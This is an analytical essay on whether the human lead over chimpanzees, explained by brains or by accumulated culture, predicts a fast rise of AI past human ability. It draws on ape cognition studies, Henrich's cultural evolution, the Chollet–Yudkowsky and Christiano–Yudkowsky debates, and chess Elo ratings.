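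Cantlon and Piantadosi offer a way to settle the dispute. They think humans differ from other primates in how much information they can store and pass between parts of the mind, and that this difference in amount produces differences in kind. For example, comparing a dog and its doghouse with a bird and its birdhouse means keeping four things in mind. A mind with room for only three will fail however long it tries, unless it finds a shortcut, such as a token that combines two things into one. Increasing its capacity from three to four could therefore look like a new ability, because the mind could then make the comparison and do everything else that builds on it.

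An experiment with puzzle boxes fits this account. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned a one-step or two-step solution from others, but the only participants who learned the three-step solution were children aged three and four. The theory is hard to refute, though, because it can explain almost any failure by an ape as a shortage of capacity. To test it, supporters would need to measure capacity independently and then predict which tasks apes will fail. This is difficult, as the spread of estimates for chimpanzee working memory shows.

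### Weighing evidence and playing pretend

Two recent studies found abilities in apes that many researchers had thought only humans had. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees chose where to look for food based on one clue, then received a second clue that pointed elsewhere. They mostly kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker and changed it when the new clue was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts.

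Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a harder test, in which experimenters undermined the first clue instead of outweighing it. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and took it for food, and then an experimenter pulled a stone out of the box. The stone explained the noise, so the chimpanzees no longer had that reason to expect food there, and they switched to the other box.

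The chimpanzees might have switched just because they saw an object come out. The conference abstracts of ESPP (2026), a meeting on philosophy and psychology, describe a control for this. In some trials the experimenter revealed a leaf, which can't rattle, so the noise was still evidence of food. The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch after seeing the stone than after seeing the leaf.

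Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence and evaluate it. The experiments show clearly that the animals respond to how good the evidence is, but it is harder to tell from their choices whether they think about it as evidence. An animal could give less weight to a noise once there was another explanation for it, without thinking about its own reasons.

The other study involved Kanzi, the bonobo whom Bostrom compared with Edward Witten. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) acted out scenes such as pouring imaginary juice between containers, and Kanzi correctly identified where the "juice" was. To do this, he had to keep track of a pretend situation while knowing that the containers were empty. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, an expert on animal cognition, told Science Media Centre Spain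 (2026) that this was among the clearest experimental evidence of such thinking in another species.

The tests showed that Kanzi could follow a pretend game that humans had started, but not that he could invent one. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science (*Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*) that it would be "a big leap" to compare him with two-year-olds, who routinely make up pretend games such as drinking from empty cups. Kanzi died in March 2025, and the researchers hope to test apes that grew up without language training like his, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026).

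### Are the tests fair to apes?

Kanzi's unusual upbringing matters because most apes in these studies have grown up very differently from the children. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins raise this problem in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition*. European toddlers spend every day with adults who point at things, hide them and ask where they are, but captive apes usually don't. If the toddlers do better at following a pointing finger, we can't tell from comparing the two groups whether the difference comes from species or practice.

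Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of this. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human caretakers and were bolder than the children with new people and objects. The apes' boldness was also unrelated to their social scores, so fear of the experimenters probably doesn't explain those scores. But an ape can be relaxed around people and still have little experience of what pointing means.

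Raising apes among humans seems to narrow the gap without closing it. Kanzi understood spoken sentences, but Cantlon and Piantadosi note that the sentences he produced were shorter on average than a two-year-old's. They argue that apes fall short of children even when they get more direct teaching, and no amount of training has given an ape a child's command of language. In the Ayumu experiment, the chimpanzee had practiced and the humans hadn't, which biased the comparison in his favor. Two people erased his lead at five numerals after enough training.

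A second problem is motivation. In *Two fallacies in comparisons between humans and non-humans*, Ross (2018) objects to concluding that animals can't do something just because they don't. Humans could keep records of how all their neighbors smell but don't, and dogs might think us stupid for that. Apes that have learned signs mostly use them to ask for things. They may be unable to say much else, or they may have no interest in telling stories.

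### Comparing the brains

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. By her count, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is heavily involved in reasoning and planning. She estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has about 6 billion.

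Herculano-Houzel's main finding is that the human brain has about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size, so she calls it a scaled-up primate brain. Across primate species, the number of neurons rises roughly in step with brain size, whereas in rodents the neurons become more spread out as brains get bigger, so a much larger brain has only somewhat more neurons. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and its cortex has fewer than 6 billion.

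This supports Bostrom's claim that Kanzi's and Witten's brains are basically the same except in size. Cantlon and Piantadosi, drawing on similar evidence, say that even the prefrontal cortex, which researchers once thought was special in humans, seems to have grown largely in proportion to the rest of the brain.

Human and chimpanzee brains also differ in organization, not just size. Povinelli describes work by Todd Preuss, who found a pattern of organization in the human visual cortex that chimpanzees don't have. If evolution rewired an area that researchers had assumed was nearly the same in all primates, it may have rewired others. Povinelli also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the 98.6 percent of DNA sequence that humans and chimpanzees share, since by the same kind of count we might share half of ours with a banana.

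Neuron counts at least have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that humans have two to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. That ratio doesn't establish Distance, because nobody knows how much ability each additional neuron adds. It might add very little until the brain reaches some threshold, as Cantlon and Piantadosi's account suggests. The brain comparison is more useful for Cause, because it makes it plausible that individual humans are better at thinking than individual chimpanzees. But we can't use it to work out how much of the human lead comes from our brains and how much from accumulated culture.

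### How far the ranking holds

The table sorts the main abilities by which species does better. Many entries come from tests of toddlers or of very few animals.

| Ability | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two amounts is larger | Shared | Toddlers and chimpanzees did about equally well (Herrmann and colleagues) |
| Expecting someone to act on a false belief | Shared in a simple form | Apes pass tests designed for infants (Bugnyar) |
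| Changing a choice when evidence changes | Shared | Chimpanzees follow a model of rational revision (Schleihauf and colleagues) |
| Keeping track of pretend objects | Shared, at least with one bonobo | Kanzi followed games that humans started (Bastos and Krupenye) |
| Reaching food with a stick | Better in chimpanzees | Compared with toddlers only (Herrmann and colleagues) |
| Recalling nine numerals after a brief look | Better in one chimpanzee | Ayumu, with far more practice than most people (Matsuzawa) |
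| Balanced play in a matching game | Better in chimpanzees | One game, without talking (Martin and colleagues) |
| Learning from a demonstration | Better in humans | Toddlers were far ahead (Herrmann and colleagues) |
| Comparing one relation with another | Better in humans | Chimpanzees can do it with the help of tokens (Cantlon and Piantadosi) |
| Making and using many kinds of tools | Better in humans | Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds (Cantlon and Piantadosi) |
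| Language with full grammar | Only in humans, among apes | Kanzi's sentences stayed very short (Cantlon and Piantadosi) |
| Written mathematics and science | Only in humans | Nobody has reported them in another species |

The entries marked "only in humans" might need further qualification. Ross points out that an ability missing in our closest relatives could still have evolved in more distant species. His example is that birds fly but lizards, which he treats as their nearest living relatives, don't. He thinks whales, elephants, parrots and crows might have something like language, though he admits there is no direct evidence for this.

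A slightly weaker version of Order holds for adult humans and chimpanzees. If Ayumu's lead at nine numerals and the results of the matching game hold up, humans aren't better at everything. But they would still come first across any broad list of mental tasks, unless it gave enormous weight to a few tasks such as remembering a briefly displayed screen.

The ranking is much less robust for the toddlers and chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested. The children did better than the chimpanzees on nine tasks and worse on three, and there was no significant difference on the other four. With equal weight on all 16 tasks, the children average 69 percent and the chimpanzees 59. The chimpanzees would come first if reaching food with a stick counted five times as much as any other task, a weighting that a forager in a forest might well choose.

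Including other animals makes a single ranking even harder to defend. Herrmann and colleagues report that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live with humans. Monkeys did about as well as apes on much of the test battery, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens, whose last common ancestor with apes lived more than 300 million years ago.

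## How much of the human advantage comes from accumulated culture

According to the premise of Cause, humans are ahead of chimpanzees because individual human brains are better at thinking. But human adults also rely on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that millions of people have built up over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent. If culture accounts for most of the human lead, a better brain may bring much less power on its own than the staircase suggests.

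### The timing problem

Human brains reached their present size long before humans became powerful. *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, a study of fossil skulls, reports that the brains of *Homo sapiens* were already within today's range of sizes 300,000 years ago. But only skulls less than 35,000 years old have the same rounded shape as ours, so the brain's organization may have kept evolving until then.

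The rough dates for farming, cities and writing below come from *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the chimpanzee comparison.

| Development | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Brain size within today's range | 300,000 |
| Brain shape like today's | 100,000 to 35,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 |
| First known city | 9,000 |
| Writing | 5,000 |
| Modern experimental science | 400 |

People with brains as large as ours therefore spent about 96 percent of their history without farming and more than 98 percent without writing. Even if we count only from 35,000 years ago, about two-thirds of that time passed before anyone farmed.

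Fossil skulls don't show how the brain was wired, so a late change inside the brain could have left no trace in them. But people began farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, and it would be a strange coincidence if the same mutation had spread through all of those populations just beforehand. The warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age is a more likely explanation for the timing.

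By the time farming began, humans had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees still lived only in Africa. So the writer David Chapman, whom one participant in the discussion quotes, goes too far when he says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Another participant points out that early humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from each other.

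Still, most of the growth in human power came later, without any known change in the brain that could explain it. A brain like ours is not enough to produce cities and science, but it may be necessary, since chimpanzees have had the same 12,000 years and produced neither.

### Stranded explorers and lost boats

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his best evidence comes from explorers who got stranded in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They ate large amounts of nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe, and both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

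Burke and Wills had ordinary human brains and a strong reason to think hard, but they lacked a recipe that generations of local people had refined. A participant in the discussion, summarizing Henrich, says that most people can learn mathematics but few would have invented Arabic numerals by themselves.

Henrich also describes groups that lost technology. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inuit in far northwest Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how.

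His most disputed example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both.

Henrich explains this with a mathematical model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few, through luck or insight, are better. Someone in a large group will probably surpass the teacher, so the skill improves, but even the best pupil in a small group may fall short, and the skill then declines a little with each generation.

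The anthropologist Dwight Read and other critics doubt that Tasmania fits the model. They think hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment and way of life than on how many people they can learn from. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and other game were a better use of their time, and warm clothing because the climate had become milder. The lost kayaks are harder to explain this way, because the Greenlanders took them up again once someone showed them how.

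### Children, chimpanzees and capuchins with a puzzle box

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) investigated why other animals don't accumulate culture as we do. They gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The animals won carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children won stickers that got bigger and more attractive at each stage.

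| | Children | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time each group had with the box | 2.5 hours | 30 hours | 53 hours |
| Reached the third stage | 15 of 35 | 1 of 33 | None |
| Got as far as the second stage | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Times one taught another directly | 23 | None | None |
| Times one gave another a reward | 215 | None | None |

In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve all three stages in front of the others, but this made little difference. Among the children, those who got more help got further. All 15 who reached the third stage had received instruction from other children, received gifts from them, or mostly copied what they saw, and at least two of these were true of 86 percent of them. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had none of this support.

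Dean and colleagues also tested explanations that had little to do with teaching or copying. Dominant chimpanzees didn't keep the others away from the box, and the group didn't ignore low-ranking members who were using it. Chimpanzees also didn't lose interest after winning their first carrot. Theft didn't seem to hold anyone back either, since individuals that lost more to theft tended to do better, presumably because they had more to steal.

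The psychologist Robert Kurzban cautioned in Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)* that the link between help and success is a correlation. The primatologist Victoria Horner asked in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* whether the children would have been so relaxed about sharing if they had been working for candy.

A later experiment undermined the main conclusion. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for 20 minutes each. Some reached the third stage with nobody to copy or teach them. Many researchers reserve the term "cumulative culture" for skills that no individual could invent alone, and the box task doesn't meet that requirement. Others apply the term to any process in which a skill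 improves as it passes from one individual to the next, and the task still fits that looser definition.

### A skill that chimpanzees could learn but did not invent

Chimpanzees can learn from each other, but some researchers think they never copy know-how. This view is called the zone of latent solutions hypothesis. It holds that seeing others use a tool may draw a chimpanzee's attention to it, but each animal works out the technique for itself. Chimpanzee culture would then consist only of things any chimpanzee could invent.

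van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and let the drawer slide back. The box then released a few peanuts.

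The researchers left a box and about 75 balls with each of two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, for three months. The chimpanzees wanted the peanuts enough that each group broke the lid off once, but none of them solved the box. The boxes then stayed in the enclosures for another eight months with less supervision, and nobody found a ball inside.

The researchers then trained one female from each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. Once these two were using the box in front of the others, 14 more chimpanzees learned the skill within two months. One female, Rachel, first succeeded after watching nine successful attempts, while Renate watched 406 and never learned.

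Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared the order in which chimpanzees learned the skill with how often each had watched others succeed. They estimated that an average chimpanzee that had watched ten solutions would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had watched none, with 5.6 being the low end of a very wide range. The experiment can't show what the learners copied. They might have learned the whole sequence by watching, or learned only that the balls mattered and worked out the rest.

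This is strong evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they would be unlikely to invent, but weaker evidence of cumulative culture, because humans supplied the solution and no chimpanzee improved on it. Wild chimpanzees may have improved on their own techniques. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's argument that some of their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey look like later additions to simpler ones. But researchers have inferred that history from differences between groups and have not seen it happen.

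### Why brains and culture are hard to separate

Chimpanzees could have the beginnings of culture and still accumulate very little, because accumulation depends heavily on how accurately they copy. Suppose each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly from the one before. The expected number of learners up to and including the first who gets it wrong is:

1 / (1 − *p*)

This is 2 if *p* is 50 percent, 10 if it is 90 percent and 20 if it is 95 percent. The small rise from 90 to 95 percent doubles how long a skill survives, and so how long others have to improve it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) uses this example, from work by Lewis and Laland, to show how culture could suddenly become much more useful as a species gets better at learning.

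The strongest reply to the timing problem is that the capacity for culture comes from the brain. Even Kanzi, who grew up among humans, didn't acquire a child's command of language, and toddlers in the 2007 test battery were far better than apes at learning from a demonstration.

Other critics think Henrich underrates individual reasoning. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans evolved to survive by reasoning about cause and effect, cooperating and sharing what they know through language. His book *Rationality* (2021) opens with the San of the Kalahari, who track animals by drawing conclusions from faint prints and debating them. Trackers learn much of this skill from their culture, but they still have to work out for themselves where a particular antelope went that morning. Someone also had to think of each improvement that culture preserved, even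 if luck played a part.

We therefore can't divide the human lead into a share for brains and a share for culture, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. But we can compare cases where one of them is roughly constant. People today and people 30,000 years ago have similar brains, so culture explains nearly all of the difference in what they can do. A child and a chimpanzee in the same household have access to the same culture, so the difference in what they learn comes mainly from their brains. Cause is right about the second comparison but doesn't address the first, which includes the rockets and skyscrapers that make the chimpanzee analogy vivid.

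### Steps from zero to one

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the human lead came from two changes that can happen only once. Humans gained symbolic language, which lets us form and share complex concepts, and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have neither, so Vinding calls these steps from zero to one. A later mind could have better theories and machines, but it couldn't repeat the change from having no theories to having some.

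Vinding gives biology as an example. Before Darwin and his successors, nobody understood how species evolved. Now we know the basic mechanism, and Vinding expects further work to matter less than that discovery. Vinding also notes that both leaps happened mostly between early and modern humans, as people exchanged ideas and built on them. If so, we shouldn't expect improving one machine's "brain" to produce a comparable leap by itself.

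The zero in this argument is an oversimplification, since van Leeuwen's chimpanzees can pass on a skill that they probably would not have invented. We also don't know that there are only two such steps. An ape without language could hardly have identified language as something it lacked, and we might be just as unable to name a third step. Repetition could therefore still be true, though the mere possibility of a third step isn't evidence for it.

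Even if Vinding is right, later growth can be enormous. By his definition, everything since the first improved tools has been a difference of amount, including the growth in human energy use from campfires to hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A band of hunters from 30,000 years ago had language and technology, but would have had no chance against a modern army. The zero-to-one argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Repetition than to Power.

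### Chollet and Yudkowsky in 2017

Chollet, the designer of the ARC tests, argued more broadly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He thought a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more in our world than a smart person does. He also argued that no single human can build an AI smarter than themselves, and he expected the same limit to apply to any single AI. He expected civilization to keep improving AI at about the pace it has improved everything else.

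Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. His most frequent reply was that Chollet's arguments would also rule out the human lead over chimpanzees. If an environment limits how intelligent its inhabitants can be, why didn't it keep humans at the chimpanzees' level?

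Chollet had pointed out that children who grow up without human contact never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky compared this to vision. The part of the brain that handles sight develops badly in an animal that never sees light, but this doesn't mean light contains the instructions for building it. Natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop in the dark, or without other people, because almost no one grew up that way. This is a good answer about feral children, but it doesn't cover Henrich's explorers. Burke and Wills had grown up among people and had fully developed minds, yet they died because they lacked particular information.

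Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at:

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

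After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about 67 percent. A program that always predicts 73 percent does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, but the rule does well with a coin of any bias. A person is more general still, because people also notice patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. All of these methods depend on the universe having patterns, which ours does. Yudkowsky argues that humans are more general than octopuses in the same practical sense, and that this is why humans can work on the Moon.

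His main example of a machine that could do without culture was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, surpassed them all in three days. This refutes any general claim that one system can't overtake a civilization's accumulated knowledge. But Go is unusually easy to practice. Unlike preparing nardoo, it can be learned through self-play, because a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world and the rules determine who won.

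Yudkowsky also thought that civilization makes poor use of its brains. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong young players. People can exchange ideas only through slow channels such as speech and writing, so a thousand of them don't think a thousand times as well as one. Yudkowsky guessed that running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, because experiments would still take time. But if brains were never an important bottleneck, as Chollet had claimed, progress should hardly speed up at all.

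Chollet and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on the recent pace of science. Chollet called it linear, meaning each decade adds about as much as the last. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this but blamed bureaucracy, and pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially.

### Whether the human rise is evidence about AI

Yudkowsky had already addressed the timing problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He agreed that humans invented farming, science and computers without improving their brains, but he argued that we should therefore expect faster growth from an AI, which could use its discoveries to give itself more hardware and better algorithms.

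He also argued from human evolution that improving a mind doesn't get drastically harder at each step. *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*, although he called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The timing problem weakens the argument, because if we measure the gain by what humans can do today, we credit evolution with farming and science, which came much later. The gain was much smaller when measured by what early *Homo sapiens* could do.

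Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 blog post that the sudden human rise is weak evidence about AI, because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at science would have had no more offspring, so simple improvements in that ability could have gone undiscovered for millions of years. Once social learning began to improve reproductive success, evolution started selecting for it, and human abilities rose quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system more useful than the last. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise without a sudden jump, although he thinks it could still rise very fast.

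In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, yet their descendants used much the same brains to build nuclear power plants. Humans and chimpanzees also differ by relatively few genes. He concluded that a small change in design can open up many new abilities at once, whether or not anyone is aiming for them. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, and had given no reason to expect it to develop smoothly.

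Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He gave about a 50 percent chance that a simple change could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and only a 30 percent chance that AI developers will keep finding all such simple, powerful changes. Researchers can overlook things too, as when the field of AI neglected neural networks for years after a famous book criticized an early version. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how valuable culture would become.

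In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope gives a more specific reason to expect no repeat of the human jump. Until culture took off, each animal learned a great deal during its life, but nearly all of that learning was lost when it died. Evolution kept only slight changes to the genes. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, progress was bound to speed up dramatically. AI developers don't throw away everything a model has learned after each small adjustment to it, so there is no equivalent waste for a new kind of AI to eliminate.

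### What AI systems inherit

Language models start with a large part of humanity's written culture. A model can tell a stranded traveler how to prepare nardoo because somebody wrote it down. One participant in the discussion of the chimpanzee comparison suggests that a language model trained with today's methods in 1950 might not have been able to do much, because there was no internet to learn from. On the cultural account, these models already have the accumulated knowledge that separates modern humans from early ones, so they would have to add to it to get far beyond us.

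How quickly they could do so depends on what limits discovery. If the main limit is the quality of thinking, as Yudkowsky believes, a better mind could find much that humans have missed in what they already know. If the limit is trial and error, even a brilliant machine would have to wait for crops to grow and patients to recover. The answer probably differs by field, with progress in mathematics depending mostly on the quality of thinking and progress in medicine depending much more on trial and error.

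The cultural account makes a single brilliant AI working in isolation less worrying, and it is sometimes used to argue that fears of AI are exaggerated. But it also attributes human power to the ability to pass on knowledge and build on it, which software can do extremely well. A human expert needs decades of training and then dies, while an AI system can pass on everything it has learned by being copied, so *p* in the formula for copying would be very close to 1. A large population of such systems might therefore accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do, even if no single system could think anything that a person couldn't.

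## How wide the range of human ability is

The staircase puts all humans on a single step, and so treats the difference between the least and most gifted people as small compared with the gaps below and above us. Yudkowsky makes the same claim in *My Childhood Role Model* by drawing the village idiot and Einstein at nearly the same point on a scale of intelligence. If he is right, a machine that reaches the level of an ordinary person should pass the greatest scientists soon afterward, as Bostrom predicted. Machines have already gone from beginner to champion at several skills, and we can look up how long it took.

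### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's argument is about brain design. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, and he regards any genetic differences between them as minor "engine tweaks". He says a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. Hofstadter, who wanted Einstein far to the right on the intelligence scale, may have been thinking about what the two men could do.

Shared brain parts are weak evidence that the drawing is accurate. One reader pointed out in the comments that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that standard it would belong next to Einstein too.

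Another commenter, Anna Salamon, suggested that people were mixing up two scales. One measures how much design effort is needed to build a mind, and the other measures how much that mind can accomplish, such as solving complex problems or inventing technology. On the scale of design effort, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously far larger than any gap between humans, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. This is less obvious on the scale of accomplishment, since a chimpanzee and the village idiot have both contributed nothing to physics, while Einstein contributed a great deal.

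Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters thought. He said anyone can make Einstein's lead look enormous by choosing a biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He asked whether any scale that seemed natural to a chimpanzee, or to a vastly superior machine, would separate the two men so widely. He also wanted to compare minds rather than their accomplishments, because if one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum, only the other would become famous.

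He supported this with a thought experiment. Suppose a virus killed so many people with high IQs that the IQ distribution moved down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, but they would be people who might otherwise have managed a McDonald's. Teachers would have treated them as bright from childhood, and they would have grown into the role.

This shows that a person's career depends partly on their rank among other people, but not that the new physicists would discover as much as the old ones. On a bell curve, people at least three standard deviations above today's average would become about 43 times rarer, going from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 32,000. Any discoveries that depend on such people would probably come later.

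The complaint about biased scales also applies to Yudkowsky's own scale. Counting brain parts or genetic changes makes humans look alike, while counting theories of relativity makes them look different. We can learn more by picking one skill that people and machines both have and comparing the human range with the range that machines have covered.

### Chess ratings

Chess is the best-documented case because players have ratings on a common scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Elo ratings predict results. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and if the gap between two players' ratings is *d*, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

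1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

For a gap of 700 points, *d*/400 is 1.75, and 10^1.75 is about 56. The weaker player's expected score is therefore 1/57, or about 1.7 percent, which is equivalent to drawing three or four games in a hundred and losing the rest.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 200 | 24 percent |
| 400 | 9 percent |
| 700 | 1.7 percent |
| 2,582 | about 1 in 2.9 million |

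This is the Rasch formula with a different unit, since one Rasch unit equals about 174 Elo points. Elo therefore gives more than a ranking. As long as the formula holds, each additional 400-point gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, anywhere on the scale. But players separated by the same number of points need not differ by the same amount in how well they understand chess.

Vinding uses Elo chess ratings to test a common version of the staircase, in which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100, while a future AI scores hundreds of points more. An early beginner at chess has a rating of about 300. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would be at about 3600. Human ratings therefore span about 2,580 points, while a perfect machine would be only about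 720 points above Carlsen, which is roughly the gap between Carlsen and a strong club player.

### How firm the ceiling is

The figure of 3600 is much less certain than Carlsen's rating. A similar estimate comes from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, had a chess program judge the moves of rated players, and fitted a straight line to the results:

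rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The error is roughly how much value a player gives up per move, on a scale based on the value of a pawn. Players rated 2700 had an average error of 0.0572, which the fitted line converts to a rating of 2689. Perfect play has no error, so its rating would be 3571. But Regan fitted the line only to players rated between 2200 and 2700, and extended it almost 900 points beyond them.

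Regan also checked the estimate by supposing that a player rated 2800, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent. Nobody knows whether Kramnik could, but if he did and lost the other 49, his score would be 1 percent. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of 798 points, so the perfect opponent's rating would be just under 3600.

*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from Regan's seminar at the University at Buffalo, gives a wider range of 3500 to 4000. According to the notes, the best current chess engines could plausibly score at least 25 percent against any opponent if their play were slightly randomized so that nobody could prepare for their exact moves. That score corresponds to a gap of about 190 rating points, so even a perfect player would be rated no higher than the 3800s.

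The same notes show that estimates based on move quality depend heavily on the method. One measure, the share of moves that match an engine's first choice, puts the rating of perfect play above 5000. A newer straight-line fit to average error puts it at 3193, which engines passed years ago. The program that analyzed the moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200 itself, and according to the notes, estimates above 3100 from these data alone should not be trusted.

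Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that ratings will level off near 4000 because perfect chess is probably a draw. Once a player can always hold the draw, opponents can't gain points by playing better. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but the figure of 4000 is Friedel's own estimate.

Chess engines have already reached the ceiling that Vinding cites. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a history by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports a top engine rating of 3558 in July 2020. The seminar notes imply a rating in the 3600s for Stockfish 17, one of the strongest engines of 2025. These ratings come mainly from games between engines, so they are only loosely comparable to human ratings.

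Vinding's comparison holds fairly well despite this uncertainty. A ceiling of 4000 would be 1,118 points above Carlsen, which is still less than half of the human range. Even if we start the human range at 800, as AI Impacts does, it is almost twice as wide as that gap.

Chess can't test the rest of Yudkowsky's drawing. No chimpanzee has a chess rating, so we can't compare the human range with the gap below it. Much of the range also comes from practice, since Carlsen was once a beginner with much the same brain. The possibility of a draw limits how far ahead a better player can get, and science and business may have no such limit.

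### How long machines took to cross the human range

According to AI Impacts, a chess program played at a beginner's level of about 800 in 1957, although the sources for such early ratings are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it had the higher rating. AI Impacts therefore dates the point when programs passed the best human to 2006, 49 years after the beginner-level program. By then Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, and the human record was Kasparov's 2851.

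AI Impacts also studied English draughts (known in America as checkers) in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the board game Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the computer war game StarCraft in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

| Game | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level or beyond |
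|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years |
| Draughts | About 4 years, and under 10 | About 38 years |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years, to high professional level |

In these games, programs usually reached the beginner's level quickly and then took decades to cross the human range. Bostrom forecast nearly the reverse, with slow progress to the level of the village idiot and quick progress after that. But a chess beginner's weakness is specific to chess. Programmers could write a weak chess program without solving vision, language or anything else that the beginner does well.

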